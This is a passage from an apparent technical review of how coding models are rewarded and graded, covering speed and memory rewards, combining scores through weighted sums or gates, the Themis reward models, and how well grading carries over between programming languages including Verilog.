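Shypula and colleagues used their simulated timings to build almost 78,000 training pairs, each with a slow C++ program and a faster one by the same programmer. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a selection of these and on further programs written by a model. Taking the best of eight attempts at each test program, it made the programs 6.86 times as fast on average, compared with 3.66 times for the human programmers' edits. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 95% of the programs. A fine-tuned CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters made the programs 5.65 times as fast, but produced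 a correct version for only 71% of them.

Reinforcement learning lets a coding model learn from timings of its own programs. Du and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B to revise a program after seeing its measured performance. The reward adds separate scores for format, correctness and efficiency. The efficiency score depends on

gain = (old measurement − new measurement) / old measurement

so cutting the time from 4 seconds to 1 gives a gain of 0.75. Over successive rounds of revision, the share of problems the trained model solved rose from 47% to 62%. The model also became more erratic. Before training, 0.7% of its answers were faster than every human solution to the problem and 0.3% were slower than every one. Afterwards, the figures were 8.0% and 7.3%. Part of the increase in very slow programs comes from solving more problems, but they also rose from about 1% to 12% of the correct answers.

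Chambon and colleagues set a harder task, in which the coding model must write a fast program on its first attempt without seeing any timings. They compared many rewards on contest problems. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. A program counts as fast only if it is correct and ranks in the fastest half, or the fastest 30%, of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Correct and in fastest 30% |
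|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Original and new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correct programs earn more for a lower average time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correctness and speed scores added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 if correct and in the fastest 30%, otherwise −1 | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

Giving a higher reward for a lower average running time hardly improved on using better tests alone, and it reduced correctness by almost four points. Adding the correctness and speed scores together reduced correctness further, because a fast but wrong program still received part of the reward. The all-or-nothing reward worked best. Chambon and colleagues found that rewards with finer gradations gave weaker speed results, and they suggest that a coarse threshold keeps some timing noise from reaching the coding model.

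The all-or-nothing reward also worked with larger models, though correctness suffered in one of them. With CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, the share of programs that were correct and in the fastest half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, and correctness stayed at about 70%. With Qwen 2.5 32B, the share rose from 21.1% to 39.6%. Its correctness was 55.7%, slightly better than with the original tests but below the 60.0% it reached when the new tests were the only reward. Giving correct but slow programs some credit kept correctness at 59.3%, and 37.6% of programs were still both correct and in the fastest half.

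Much of the speed probably came from better implementation rather than better algorithms. The trained CWM found improvements in growth rate 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the fastest human solutions.

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, had a different problem. Their tasks cover systems code in six languages, such as routines that search logs or decode packed data, and the untrained Qwen3-32B solved only 11.1% of them. When every attempt fails, there are no meaningful times to compare. They therefore gave failed programs small scores that rise with progress, from −0.05 for an answer with no code to 0.10 for a program that runs but gives wrong output. A correct program earns at least 0.15. Beyond that, its reward depends mainly on how far it moves from a plain baseline program towards an expert's version:

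share of gap closed = (baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's version takes 2, a program that takes 4 seconds has closed 6/8 of the gap, or 0.75. It gets another 0.16 for beating the baseline, and would get 0.10 more if it matched the expert. Measuring against each task's own gap lets the same reward work for tasks that take seconds and tasks that take milliseconds.

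| Reward | Correct | Faster than the baseline | At least as fast as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% |
| Staged reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% |

Training on correctness alone made the model solve many more tasks, but over a third of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline. With the staged reward, that share fell to 15%. The evidence for the individual parts of the reward is weaker. When Jing and colleagues removed only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert, correctness fell to 39.9%. That drop is surprisingly large for such a small term, so results may vary a lot by chance between training runs.

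The speed gains carried over only modestly to *EffiBench-X*, where the trained model's programs were on average 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both solved. In a thesis, Curti (2026) found no consistent speed gain from either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and attributed this to noisy measurements.

Speeding up whole projects is harder still. Chambon and colleagues cite results from SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of speed improvements to real repositories, on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speedup. In a repository, an agent first has to find which code is slow under a realistic workload, whereas the slow part of a contest solution is usually somewhere in one short program. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

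### Rewarding lower memory use

Memory is worth measuring separately because a fast program can waste it, as the second version of `unique` does. *Correctness isn't Efficiency* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that correct solutions to the same task can differ widely in how much memory they use. A grader can record peak memory use, which determines whether a program fits on a device, or add up memory use over the whole run. The total is the same for 100 megabytes used for two seconds as for 200 megabytes used for one second, so it also rewards speed.

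Du and colleagues trained on time, peak memory and this total, choosing the measure according to the user's instruction. They scored each answer by the share of human solutions it matched or beat. When the instruction was to save both time and memory, the average score for peak memory rose from 13.2% for the untrained model to 48.1% for the trained one after ten rounds of revision. Much of that increase came from the trained model solving more problems. The spread widened here too, and 10.3% of the trained model's answers used more memory than any human solution.

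Fine-tuning on efficient examples can also reduce memory use. In *EffiCoder* (2024), it cut the average peak memory of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's programs by 23%, from 47.3 to 36.3 megabytes. Curti likewise found that fine-tuning improved memory use, but that reinforcement learning tended to worsen it even as more programs became correct. Reinforcement learning may not reduce memory use unless the reward includes it.

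### When a prediction is useful

A model can often predict which program is faster by reading the code. In the first version of `unique`, it can identify that `x not in kept` searches a list once per item. It can't determine from the function alone whether real lists have ten items or 100,000, or how the program will behave on a particular processor.

Prediction is most useful for code that a grader can't run. Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024) used it for this in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*. They had timings for millions of contest solutions, but wanted their coding model to learn from other kinds of program too, so they used Gemini to write 10,000 more problems, each with a fast and a slow solution that nobody timed. They trained a reward model on pairs from both sources. They used the Bradley-Terry penalty, but subtracted a margin, m, from the fast program's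 lead over the slow one in score before calculating it. For timed pairs, m is the slow program's time divided by the fast program's time, up to a maximum of 3. If the slow program takes twice as long, a lead of 3 points gets the same penalty as a lead of 1 point would without the margin. The reward model therefore learns to separate programs' scores further when their speeds differ more. For untimed pairs, m is zero.

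The reward model gave the faster program the higher score in 93% of held-out pairs. This is a good result, but the pairs were easy to rank because, for contest problems, the fast program came from the five fastest solutions and the slow one from the slowest half. In reinforcement learning, a grader often has to compare attempts that are much closer in speed, and the 93% figure does not measure how well the model would do on those.

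Nichols and colleagues used measured time as the reward wherever they could, and the reward model's score elsewhere. An incorrect contest solution earned −1, and a correct one earned the median human time divided by its own time, minus 1. A correct program that took half the median time would earn 1, and one that took twice the median time would earn −0.5. On a separate benchmark, the expected speedup over a simple baseline rose from 0.9 to 1.6 for ordinary programs, and from 1.9 to 4.5 for programs that split their work across eight processor cores. The share of correct programs also rose.

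Adding Gemini's problems helped with parallel programs but made little difference to the speed of ordinary ones. This suggests that untimed examples are most useful for code to which contest timings are least relevant. The comparison doesn't show how much the predictions themselves helped, because the coding model also saw the extra problems during fine-tuning. The reward models that Paul and colleagues trained can also score code for speed and memory use without running it.

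If timing each of 16 attempts on large inputs takes several seconds, a grader could also use a model to discard the attempts it predicts will be very slow before timing the rest. It should discard only clear cases, since the prediction may be wrong for an unusual program that is fast, and the coding model would then never be rewarded for writing it.

A model can also explain why a program is slow, which is hard to tell from the running time alone. If a judge says `unique` is slow because of its list search, a grader can check by timing the function on 10,000 different items and then on 20,000. The time should roughly quadruple if the judge is right. The coding model can use the explanation to revise its program, while the measured time remains the reward.

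### Whether faster code is harder to maintain

Programmers often object that fast code is hard to change, so rewarding speed would make code less maintainable. There is little direct evidence for or against this. The training experiments above judge programs by correctness, speed and memory, but not maintainability. Research on improving generated code often has a single aim, and several techniques in the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), such as EffiSkill and HintPilot, target only efficiency.

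The objection probably applies to only some kinds of improvement. In an example from Shypula and colleagues, replacing a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N with the formula N(N + 1)/2 makes the program both faster and shorter. The hash set in `unique` adds very little for a programmer to understand. But many of the speedups that Nichols and colleagues' model produced in numerical code came from loop unrolling, which repeats the body of a loop several times so that the processor spends less time on counting and jumping. A programmer who later changes the calculation has to change every copy.

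Jing and colleagues observe that local tidying is often enough to beat a baseline, while matching an expert may require a particular memory layout or a schedule for parallel work. If so, the last part of the speedup should conflict most with maintainability. A reward that keeps rising with speed trains the coding model to seek that part on every task, even when users would not notice the difference. With the threshold that Chambon and colleagues used, the reward stops rising once a program is in the fastest 30%, so it does not encourage the coding model to complicate the code for further speed.

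## Combining four scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a coding model to increase a single number, so a developer who grades correctness, security, maintainability and efficiency must combine the four scores. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A gate withholds the reward unless the program meets a condition, such as passing every test. A developer can also use one grader for all four qualities and specify in the prompt which one to score.

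### Weighted sums

Suppose a developer scores each quality from 0 to 1, and the coding model writes two programs that pass all the tests. One is tidy and fast but has a security hole, while the other is secure but clumsy and slow.

| | Correctness | Security | Maintainability | Efficiency | Weighted sum | Sum with a security gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
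| Insecure program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Secure program | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The insecure program loses 0.20 on security but gains 0.14 on maintainability and 0.08 on efficiency, so its total reward is 0.02 higher. If these were the only two attempts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0. Training would push the coding model firmly towards the insecure program. A gate that gives insecure programs zero reward reverses the ranking.

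The developer could raise the weight on security instead. A weight above 0.22 puts the secure program ahead in this example, and a weight above 0.3 does so for any two equally correct programs, because maintainability and efficiency together contribute at most that much. But if security's weight is 0.35, the weights on security, maintainability and efficiency add up to 0.65. A program that fails every test but is otherwise perfect would then beat a correct program that scores zero on everything else. To avoid both problems, each weight has to exceed the sum of the smaller weights, as with 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Even these weights guarantee the order of priority only if correctness and security are scored as all or nothing.

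Weights also don't reliably show how much each score affects training, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. Suppose half of the attempts at a task are secure, which gives the security scores a standard deviation of 0.5. If a judge gives every attempt a maintainability score between 0.6 and 0.7, those scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.05. Security then has at least ten times as much influence as maintainability, although both have a weight of 0.2.

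A method called GDPO removes this imbalance. It normalises each score separately within the group, then adds the weighted results and normalises again across the whole batch (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026). *GDPO* (2026) tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with rewards for passing tests, keeping to a target length and running without errors. The model passed about as many tests as it did with GRPO, but fewer of its answers were too long or crashed.

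GDPO would still have favoured the insecure program. With only two attempts, it turns any difference in a score into +1 and −1, whatever its size. The insecure program therefore gets −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = +0.1 before the final step, and the secure one gets −0.1. Separate normalisation can also magnify noise, since the gap between a judge's scores of 0.6 and 0.7 may not reflect a real difference.

Related scores can also count one fault several times. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adjusts for correlation between rewards, combines seven for Python code, including rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing every test. A program with a syntax error loses all four. Improving everything at once also seems hard. The 7-billion-parameter model solved the most problems (24.1%), but the 0.5-billion-parameter model had the largest share of programs that ran faster than the reference solution (67.9%).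 That share covers only eligible programs, presumably those that work, so a small model that solves only easy problems could do well on it.

One term in the sum can also cover several qualities. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) adds up rewards for syntax, a clean report from the linter Ruff, staying close to the original model, and the particular task. Ruff reports both style problems and possible vulnerabilities, so a developer who raises the weight on its report to get safer code also rewards style more heavily.

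Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums were common in their survey and called them fragile. A score that varies on every attempt, such as similarity to a reference solution, can have more influence on the reward than a test result that is almost always a fail. They rarely found explicit normalisation, and they found no method that compared programs by Pareto dominance, under which one program beats another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Neither program in the example dominates the other, so such a method would have left them unranked.

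### Gates

Masud and colleagues advise developers to treat correctness as a condition, so that other scores can't make up for a failed test. For example, a method called Posterior-GRPO rewards good reasoning only if the resulting program works. Chambon and colleagues describe a similar gate for speed:

reward = −1 if the program is wrong, and 1 − q if it is correct

Here q is the program's rank among human solutions, from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. A fast but wrong program gets no reward for its speed. A stricter, all-or-nothing version worked best in the experiments. It rewards a program only if it is correct and ranks in the fastest 30%.

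Gates leave the model fewer rewarded attempts to learn from. Suppose 20% of a coding model's attempts at a task are correct and 30% of those are also secure. With a gate on correctness alone, 83% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one that earns a reward. With gates on both, only 6% of attempts earn a reward, and only 39% of groups contain one. Chambon and colleagues had this problem at the start of training, when every attempt received the same reward in about 40% to 50% of groups. They responded by sampling more attempts per problem. They also used larger training batches, which improved correctness by 10% to 25% across their different rewards.

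A gate can also be too strict to be useful. In some runs, Chambon and colleagues cut programs off at time limits taken from human solutions to the same problem. The coding model wrote more programs that ran fast than it did with ordinary training, but its overall correctness fell by roughly 17% to 27%.

Grading errors do more harm in a gate than in a weighted sum. In an experiment by Le and colleagues, GPT-5.2 judged security by reading the code and wrongly flagged half of the secure cases as insecure. At that rate, a gate would remove the whole reward from half of the secure programs, whereas in the weighted sum above each false alarm would lower the reward by 0.2. The fixed rules that Le and colleagues applied to a record of the run flagged only 2.3% of secure cases, so they are much better suited to a gate. Maintainability is poorly suited to a gate because it has no natural pass mark,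 unless a maintainer has written down what would block a merge, as in FrontierCode.

Developers can test a combined reward before they train on it. A single training run by Chambon and colleagues used 8 to 32 GPU servers for hours or days, so they first simulated each candidate reward by scoring human solutions of known speed and checking whether better solutions earned more. When a reward rose more steadily with quality, Qwen 2.5 7B tended to write more programs that were both correct and in the fastest 30% after training on it (rank correlation 0.79). The same check on programs like the two in the table would show that a security weight of 0.2 is too low.

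### A weighted rubric behind a test gate

Huang and colleagues at ByteDance developed a method that puts a weighted sum inside a gate. Its rubric grades how a coding agent works rather than the four qualities of the finished code, but the arrangement would suit those too.

A judge scores three or five possible next steps at a time. It gives each step 0 to 4 points on each of four equally weighted criteria: following a recommended workflow, producing useful information, advancing the solution, and avoiding errors and repetition. The agent takes the step with the highest total. Only attempts that pass the project's tests enter the training set, however high the judge scored them.

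In another version, the agent carries out three alternative stretches of five or seven steps, and the judge compares them in pairs. The judge can then see what each stretch led to, while in the step-by-step version it chooses before any of the commands run. Differences between longer stretches are also easier to see, but the agent can continue bad habits for longer before the judge can intervene.

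The researchers collected 500 successful attempts with each method and used them to fine-tune Seed-OSS-36B, an open ByteDance model. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems the model then solved.

| How they selected the training attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 28.0% |
| Tests only | 36.6% |
| Judge choosing among 3 steps, then tests | 39.3% |
| Judge choosing among 5 steps, then tests | 42.6% |
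| Judge choosing among 3 stretches of 7 steps, then tests | 40.2% |
| Judge choosing among 3 stretches of 5 steps, then tests | 40.5% |

The agent also made fewer avoidable errors, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. When it had five steps to choose from, 27.8% of attempts contained such an error, compared with 32.7% with tests only. The average attempt took 32.0 steps instead of 35.2.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the judge has to be better at programming than the model it trains. They prepared a stronger version of the coding model that solved 48.0% of the problems, while the judge could solve only 43%. Training on attempts selected by tests alone lowered the model's score to 46.8%, but training on attempts selected by both tests and the judge raised it to 50.6%. They conclude that a judge only needs to be able to check work.

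That conclusion needs qualifying because the judge had access to the original fix. It could identify a step that led towards the right file without being able to find that file itself. The tests-only method didn't have the fix, so some of the judge's advantage in the first experiment may also come from that access. Some of the differences are also small. Huang and colleagues consider the drop from 48.0% to 46.8% normal fluctuation, and the gain from 48.0% to 50.6% is only about twice as large. The six-point gain over tests alone in the main experiment is more convincing.

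The gate also discards useful work. Huang and colleagues object that tests give zero both to an orderly attempt with one small mistake at the end and to a chaotic one, yet their own method discards both. Using the judge's scores in reinforcement learning could give the orderly attempt partial credit, but they leave that to later work.

### Themis, one grader for several criteria

Paul and colleagues trained a set of reward models, called Themis, that score code on the criterion given in the prompt. A developer can ask for a security score on a login page and a memory score on a program for a small device without training a separate grader for each. Themis covers correctness, speed, memory use and security, and treats readability and maintainability as one criterion.

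Its training set has about 354,000 preference pairs. Just over a third of them (126,586) come from commits, the saved changes in a project's history. The researchers started with commits that changed a single file. They used search terms such as "memory leak" and "sql injection" to train a small classifier for each criterion, which they used to find more commits of that kind. They kept changes that were part of a merged pull request and that nobody had later reverted, taking the merge as a sign of human approval. Several open language models then checked that each change had a single clear purpose and improved the code in that respect. Commits don't come with a user's request, so a language model wrote one that either version of the code could plausibly answer.

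The other pairs are less like everyday programming. About 77,000 match a suitable piece of code with a near miss from a code-search dataset. In another 55,000, a language model inserted bugs into the worse answer. Nearly 38,000 contain model-written fixes for vulnerabilities. Two of the sources for speed and memory use include only pairs in which the better program is at least five times as efficient as the other.

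Training started from Qwen3 models and had two stages, with about 110,000 general preference pairs before the code pairs. The prompt described exactly one criterion for 65% of the pairs, all of them for 20%, and none for 15%. The description for memory, for instance, mentions efficient data structures and avoiding leaks, and tells the model to score more memory-efficient answers higher. For each pair, training minimises

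loss = −log P(preferred answer wins) − λ log P(text of preferred answer) + μ(s₁ + s₂)²

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and λ and μ are small constants. The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty. The second keeps the model able to predict the preferred code word by word, which discourages it from relying on quirks of the training pairs. The third keeps scores near zero. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add nothing to the loss, while 10.5 and 9.5 have the same gap but a squared sum of 400. Without the second and third terms, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.2%.

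The researchers also built a benchmark of 8,866 pairs. The table shows how often each grader gave the better answer the higher score. Athene-RM-70B was the strongest general reward model on every criterion except correctness, where Nemotron-70B-Reward was strongest. R3-Qwen3-14B is a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

| Criterion | Themis 32B | Themis 0.6B | Athene-RM-70B | Nemotron-70B-Reward | R3-Qwen3-14B |
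|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 94.3% | 77.0% | 87.7% | 88.8% | 56.8% |
| Speed | 85.0% | 80.0% | 67.1% | 61.3% | 41.8% |
| Memory use | 95.2% | 86.9% | 77.2% | 66.4% | 31.8% |
| Readability and maintainability | 87.6% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 65.8% | 25.0% |
| Security | 94.6% | 87.7% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 30.2% |

Athene scores well above the 50% expected from guessing, so Paul and colleagues are too harsh on it when they call existing reward models largely unusable for anything but correctness. But even the smallest Themis model, with less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters, beats it on everything except correctness.

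R3's results are so far below 50% that ties probably count as errors. Paul and colleagues point out that judges' scores are coarse, and that the judges they tested gained little from reasoning at length when scoring one answer without a reference. They suggest that a reward model does better because it bases its score on an internal representation of the whole program, which other research has found to capture many properties of code. Ties would also be a problem in training, but the result applies only to judges that score answers one at a time. On CodeJudgeBench, where judges see both programs at once, strong reasoning models picked the correct one about 80% of the time.

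### What training on one criterion does to the others

The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs for one criterion at a time. The rows show which criterion they trained it on, and the columns show what they tested.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
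| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Memory use only | 70.0% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |

A grader trained only on correctness judges speed at close to chance and maintainability not much better, so a developer can't rely on it to reward either. The full model beats each specialist on the specialist's own criterion, with the largest lead, 15 points, on maintainability. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that training on one criterion improves grading on the others. Some of the benefit may come from more data, since each specialist was trained on only part of the training set.

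Merging the five specialist models into one by combining their parameters gave an accuracy of only 77.1%. The researchers blame the Bradley-Terry formula, because it allows separately trained models to end up with very different score scales.

The criterion prompt makes less difference than the variety of the data. A version trained without criterion prompts reached 87.9%, compared with 89.8% for the full model. The gap is probably small because the two answers in a pair often differ in only one important respect, so a grader can tell which is better without knowing the criterion. The prompt should matter more when one program is safer and the other tidier, but the benchmark contains few such conflicts because the mining process removed commits with mixed purposes.

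Themis also provides no rule for settling conflicts between criteria. A developer can get separate scores for different criteria, but then has to combine them. If the prompt lists all the criteria, Themis returns one score with weights that nobody chose. The scores are also awkward to use as a pass/fail test, because training fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so a security score above zero does not mean that a program is secure.

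### How much Themis's accuracy is worth

The benchmark resembles the training data. Paul and colleagues mined commits for both in the same way, though from different projects and years, and removed training examples whose requests overlapped with the benchmark's. Language models filtered the commits and wrote the requests in both sets, so Themis may have learned those models' preferences as well as the maintainers'.

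This matters most for maintainability. Of the benchmark's 1,499 pairs for that criterion, 1,371 come from the researchers' own commit mining, and the 32-billion-parameter model gets 90.2% of them right. The other 128 come from NoFunEval, an independent collection of maintainability fixes verified with the static analyser CodeQL. On those, the same model gets 59.4% right, while the smallest Themis model gets 65.6%. With so few pairs, the smaller model's lead could be chance, but the larger model's 31-point drop is too large to be. The 88% in the main table therefore mostly measures agreement with one way of collecting examples.

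Themis does better on security. Its largest model was right on 96.0% of 173 pairs from another collection, in which language models had repaired insecure code. However, Themis had trained on many similar model-written repairs, so these pairs only partly test how well it judges unfamiliar code.

Higher accuracy on pairs does not guarantee a better grader for training. The researchers also had Themis and other reward models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem, which is closer to what a grader does in reinforcement learning. On correctness pairs, Themis 8B had scored 91.8%, against 87.4% for CodeScaler-8B, a reward model specialised in correctness. In the ranking test, both had rank correlations of about 0.44 with the test results in each of three languages. Themis 32B reached 0.50 to 0.54. There was no comparable ranking test for maintainability or security.

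Paul and colleagues did not train a coding model on Themis's scores, and no published work appears to have done so since. Researchers could train one copy of a coding model with tests alone and another with tests and Themis's scores, counting the scores only when the code passes the tests. They could then measure security by attacking the code and maintainability by making follow-up changes to it. The comparison would also show whether the model learns to write better code or just code that resembles the newer version in a commit.

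## How well grading carries over between programming languages

The same text can be correct in one programming language and faulty in another, so a grader that judges Python well may misjudge Java or C. For example, a binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the range that could still contain it. Suppose a coding model calculates the middle position as `(lo + hi) / 2`, where `lo` and `hi` are the ends of the range. In Java, an ordinary integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `lo` is 1.5 billion and `hi` is 2 billion, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program crashes when it looks up that position. The C standard doesn't define what happens after such an overflow. Python's integers grow as needed, so the sum can't overflow. But in Python 3 a single slash produces a decimal number, which can't be used as a list position, so the code needs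 `//` instead.

A grader trained mostly on Python might accept the Java version, and ordinary tests wouldn't expose the mistake, because the overflow occurs only with arrays of more than a billion items. Applying the Java rule to every language would cause a grader to reject correct Python programs for a fault they can't have.

Remainders of negative numbers also differ between languages. `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python and -1 in C. A Python program can use the remainder as an index to wrap around a list of three items, but the same code in C would read the memory just before the array.

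Other hazards hardly exist outside certain languages. A C program can read past the end of an array or use memory it has already released, while Python checks every list access. In Go, two parts of a program that run at the same time can change the same variable without coordinating, which is called a data race. Rust's compiler rejects nearly all code that could do this, so a grader has to look for data races in Go but can leave them to the compiler in Rust.

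### Why a grader may do worse in another language

A grader may be weaker in a language because it saw little of that language in training, because tests and analysis tools are missing, because the language's programmers follow different conventions, or because the rubric was written for Python. More training examples won't fix an unsuitable rubric, so a developer needs to know which cause applies.

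Most of the evidence on training data concerns writing code, not grading it, but it has some bearing on grading because Paul and colleagues cite findings that the two abilities go together. *PROBE* (2026) found that Rust had the largest share of generated code that didn't compile, especially with smaller models, and suggests that limited training data and Rust's strict memory rules are the causes. But the gap between languages depends heavily on the model. In *Multi-LCB* (2026), a set of programming problems in twelve languages, GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.1 in Python and 70.5 in Rust, while a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 74.0 in Python and 47.7 in Rust.

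The ranking of languages changes again when models repair existing code. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), seven of eleven models did best on Rust, and all eleven did worst on Go. GPT-5.5 resolved 93.0% of the Rust tasks, 78.0% of the Python and 61.9% of the Go. The Go tasks may be harder, but a shortage of training data can't explain the high Rust scores. A grader can also leave compile errors to the compiler, so it needs to know less Rust than these figures suggest.

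Paul and colleagues point out that Rust, Go and Swift compile code in whole modules, so a grader often can't run a short answer in isolation. Developers then have to rely more on graders that only read the code.

Conventions and rubrics can mislead even a grader that knows the language well. Go programmers normally check for an error after each call that can fail, and a rubric that penalises repetition would lower their scores for doing so. The rubric based on Google's Python style guide includes a criterion for type annotations, which is of little use in grading Java, where the compiler requires types anyway.

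A rubric can also be unclear whatever language the code is in. Researchers collected more than 2,400 human ratings of model-written code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift, with and without AI feedback on how to interpret the rubric. The feedback raised the consistency of the ratings (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) by up to 0.19, with the largest gains in Python and Swift. If raters need that much help even with Python, some of the disagreement in other languages probably comes from the rubric rather than the language. More consistent ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because the feedback may have steered everyone towards the same opinion.

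### Transfer among common languages

Paul and colleagues tested transfer directly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Themis, their reward model that scores code on several criteria. They trained separate copies on 50,000 preference pairs each, drawn from all eight of their languages, from Java alone or from Python alone. The table shows how often each copy scored the better program higher.

| Language tested | Trained on all eight | Trained on Java | Trained on Python |
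|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 85.2% | 81.4% | 86.0% |
| JavaScript | 83.6% | 82.1% | 83.4% |
| Java | 87.1% | 87.9% | 73.5% |
| C | 84.6% | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| C++ | 83.6% | 79.6% | 69.8% |
| C# | 82.9% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| Go | 88.0% | 75.4% | 72.6% |
| Average, including Ruby | 85.3% | 81.4% | 78.6% |

Training on Python helped most with JavaScript and Ruby, which, like Python, check the types of values only while a program runs. Training on Java helped more with C, C++ and C#, whose compilers check types beforehand. Go doesn't fit this pattern well, because its compiler also checks types, but the copy trained on Java scored 12.6 points lower on Go than the copy trained on all eight languages. Training on all eight languages instead of one lowered scores by less than a point in Python and in Java, so there is little reason to train a grader on one language unless it will only grade that language.

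Paul and colleagues describe the differences between languages as small for all the copies they trained, which understates the Python copy's drop from 86.0% on Python to 69.5% on C#. The C# figure is based on 188 pairs, but the C++ figure is based on 1,471 and is almost as low. The Python copy's average also hides some of the loss, because 29% of the benchmark's pairs are in Python. If every language counted equally, that average would be about 76%. Some of the differences down each column may reflect what the pairs test, since the C++ pairs are nearly all about correctness or speed. Comparisons along a row avoid this problem.

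The 32-billion-parameter Themis, trained on the full dataset, scores much more evenly across languages, from 89.7% on C++ to 95.2% on Java. But Paul and colleagues class all eight languages in the benchmark as high- or medium-resource, meaning that plenty of code in them is available for training. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well grading carries over to rare languages.

Evidence from code review conflicts for the same common languages. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), GPT-5.2's F1 score (precision and recall combined) ranged only from 0.516 in TypeScript to 0.573 in JavaScript. Five of the other six models were about as even across Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and C#. The exception, Qwen3 Max, scored around 0.4 in four of the languages and 0.153 in C#, a drop so sharp that it may be a technical failure.

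Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps in *AACR-Bench*. They collected 200 pull requests from 50 projects in ten languages, and 80 engineers helped verify a list of 1,505 valid review comments. An agent running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.247 in Python and 0.241 in Java, but 0.091 in Rust, 0.082 in PHP and 0.081 in TypeScript. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to uneven training data, which is plausible for Rust but not for TypeScript or PHP, since both are widely used.

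The ranking of the languages also changed with the set-up. C was one of the agent's better languages, at 0.189, but when GPT-5.2 reviewed changes without seeing the rest of the project, it scored 0.085 in C and 0.309 in C#. The same model scored only 0.095 in C# when it worked as an agent. Chance probably plays a part, because each language has just five projects and the agent running on Claude found only about a tenth of the known problems, or roughly 15 per language. The large gaps in *AACR-Bench* are therefore weak evidence that a grader will fail in a particular language, but they are a good reason to test it there.

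### Verilog, where rules about width and timing matter

Verilog code states how a chip's signals change with each tick of a clock, and how many bits each signal has. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review 114 pairs of Verilog modules, each pair containing a correct and a buggy version of the same design. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by language models, and Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation. The models reviewed one module at a time and couldn't run it.

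The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Every model except Llama 3.3 70B accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. The last column of the table below gives the reward gap, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 0.94 |
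| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.32 |

Many false rejections came from reviewers misapplying the rules of Verilog. One correct multiplier shifts a 4-bit number to the left and stores the result in 8 bits. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it on the grounds that the shift would cut the result to 4 bits, but Verilog widens the number to match the 8-bit destination before shifting it. Other reviewers invented requirements about timing or how a circuit should reset, or rejected constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, the newer version of the language.

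Width rules also hid real bugs. One module gave a 4-bit constant the value 20, which becomes 4 because 4 bits can only hold values up to 15. Two states of the circuit then had the same number. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini both missed the bug.

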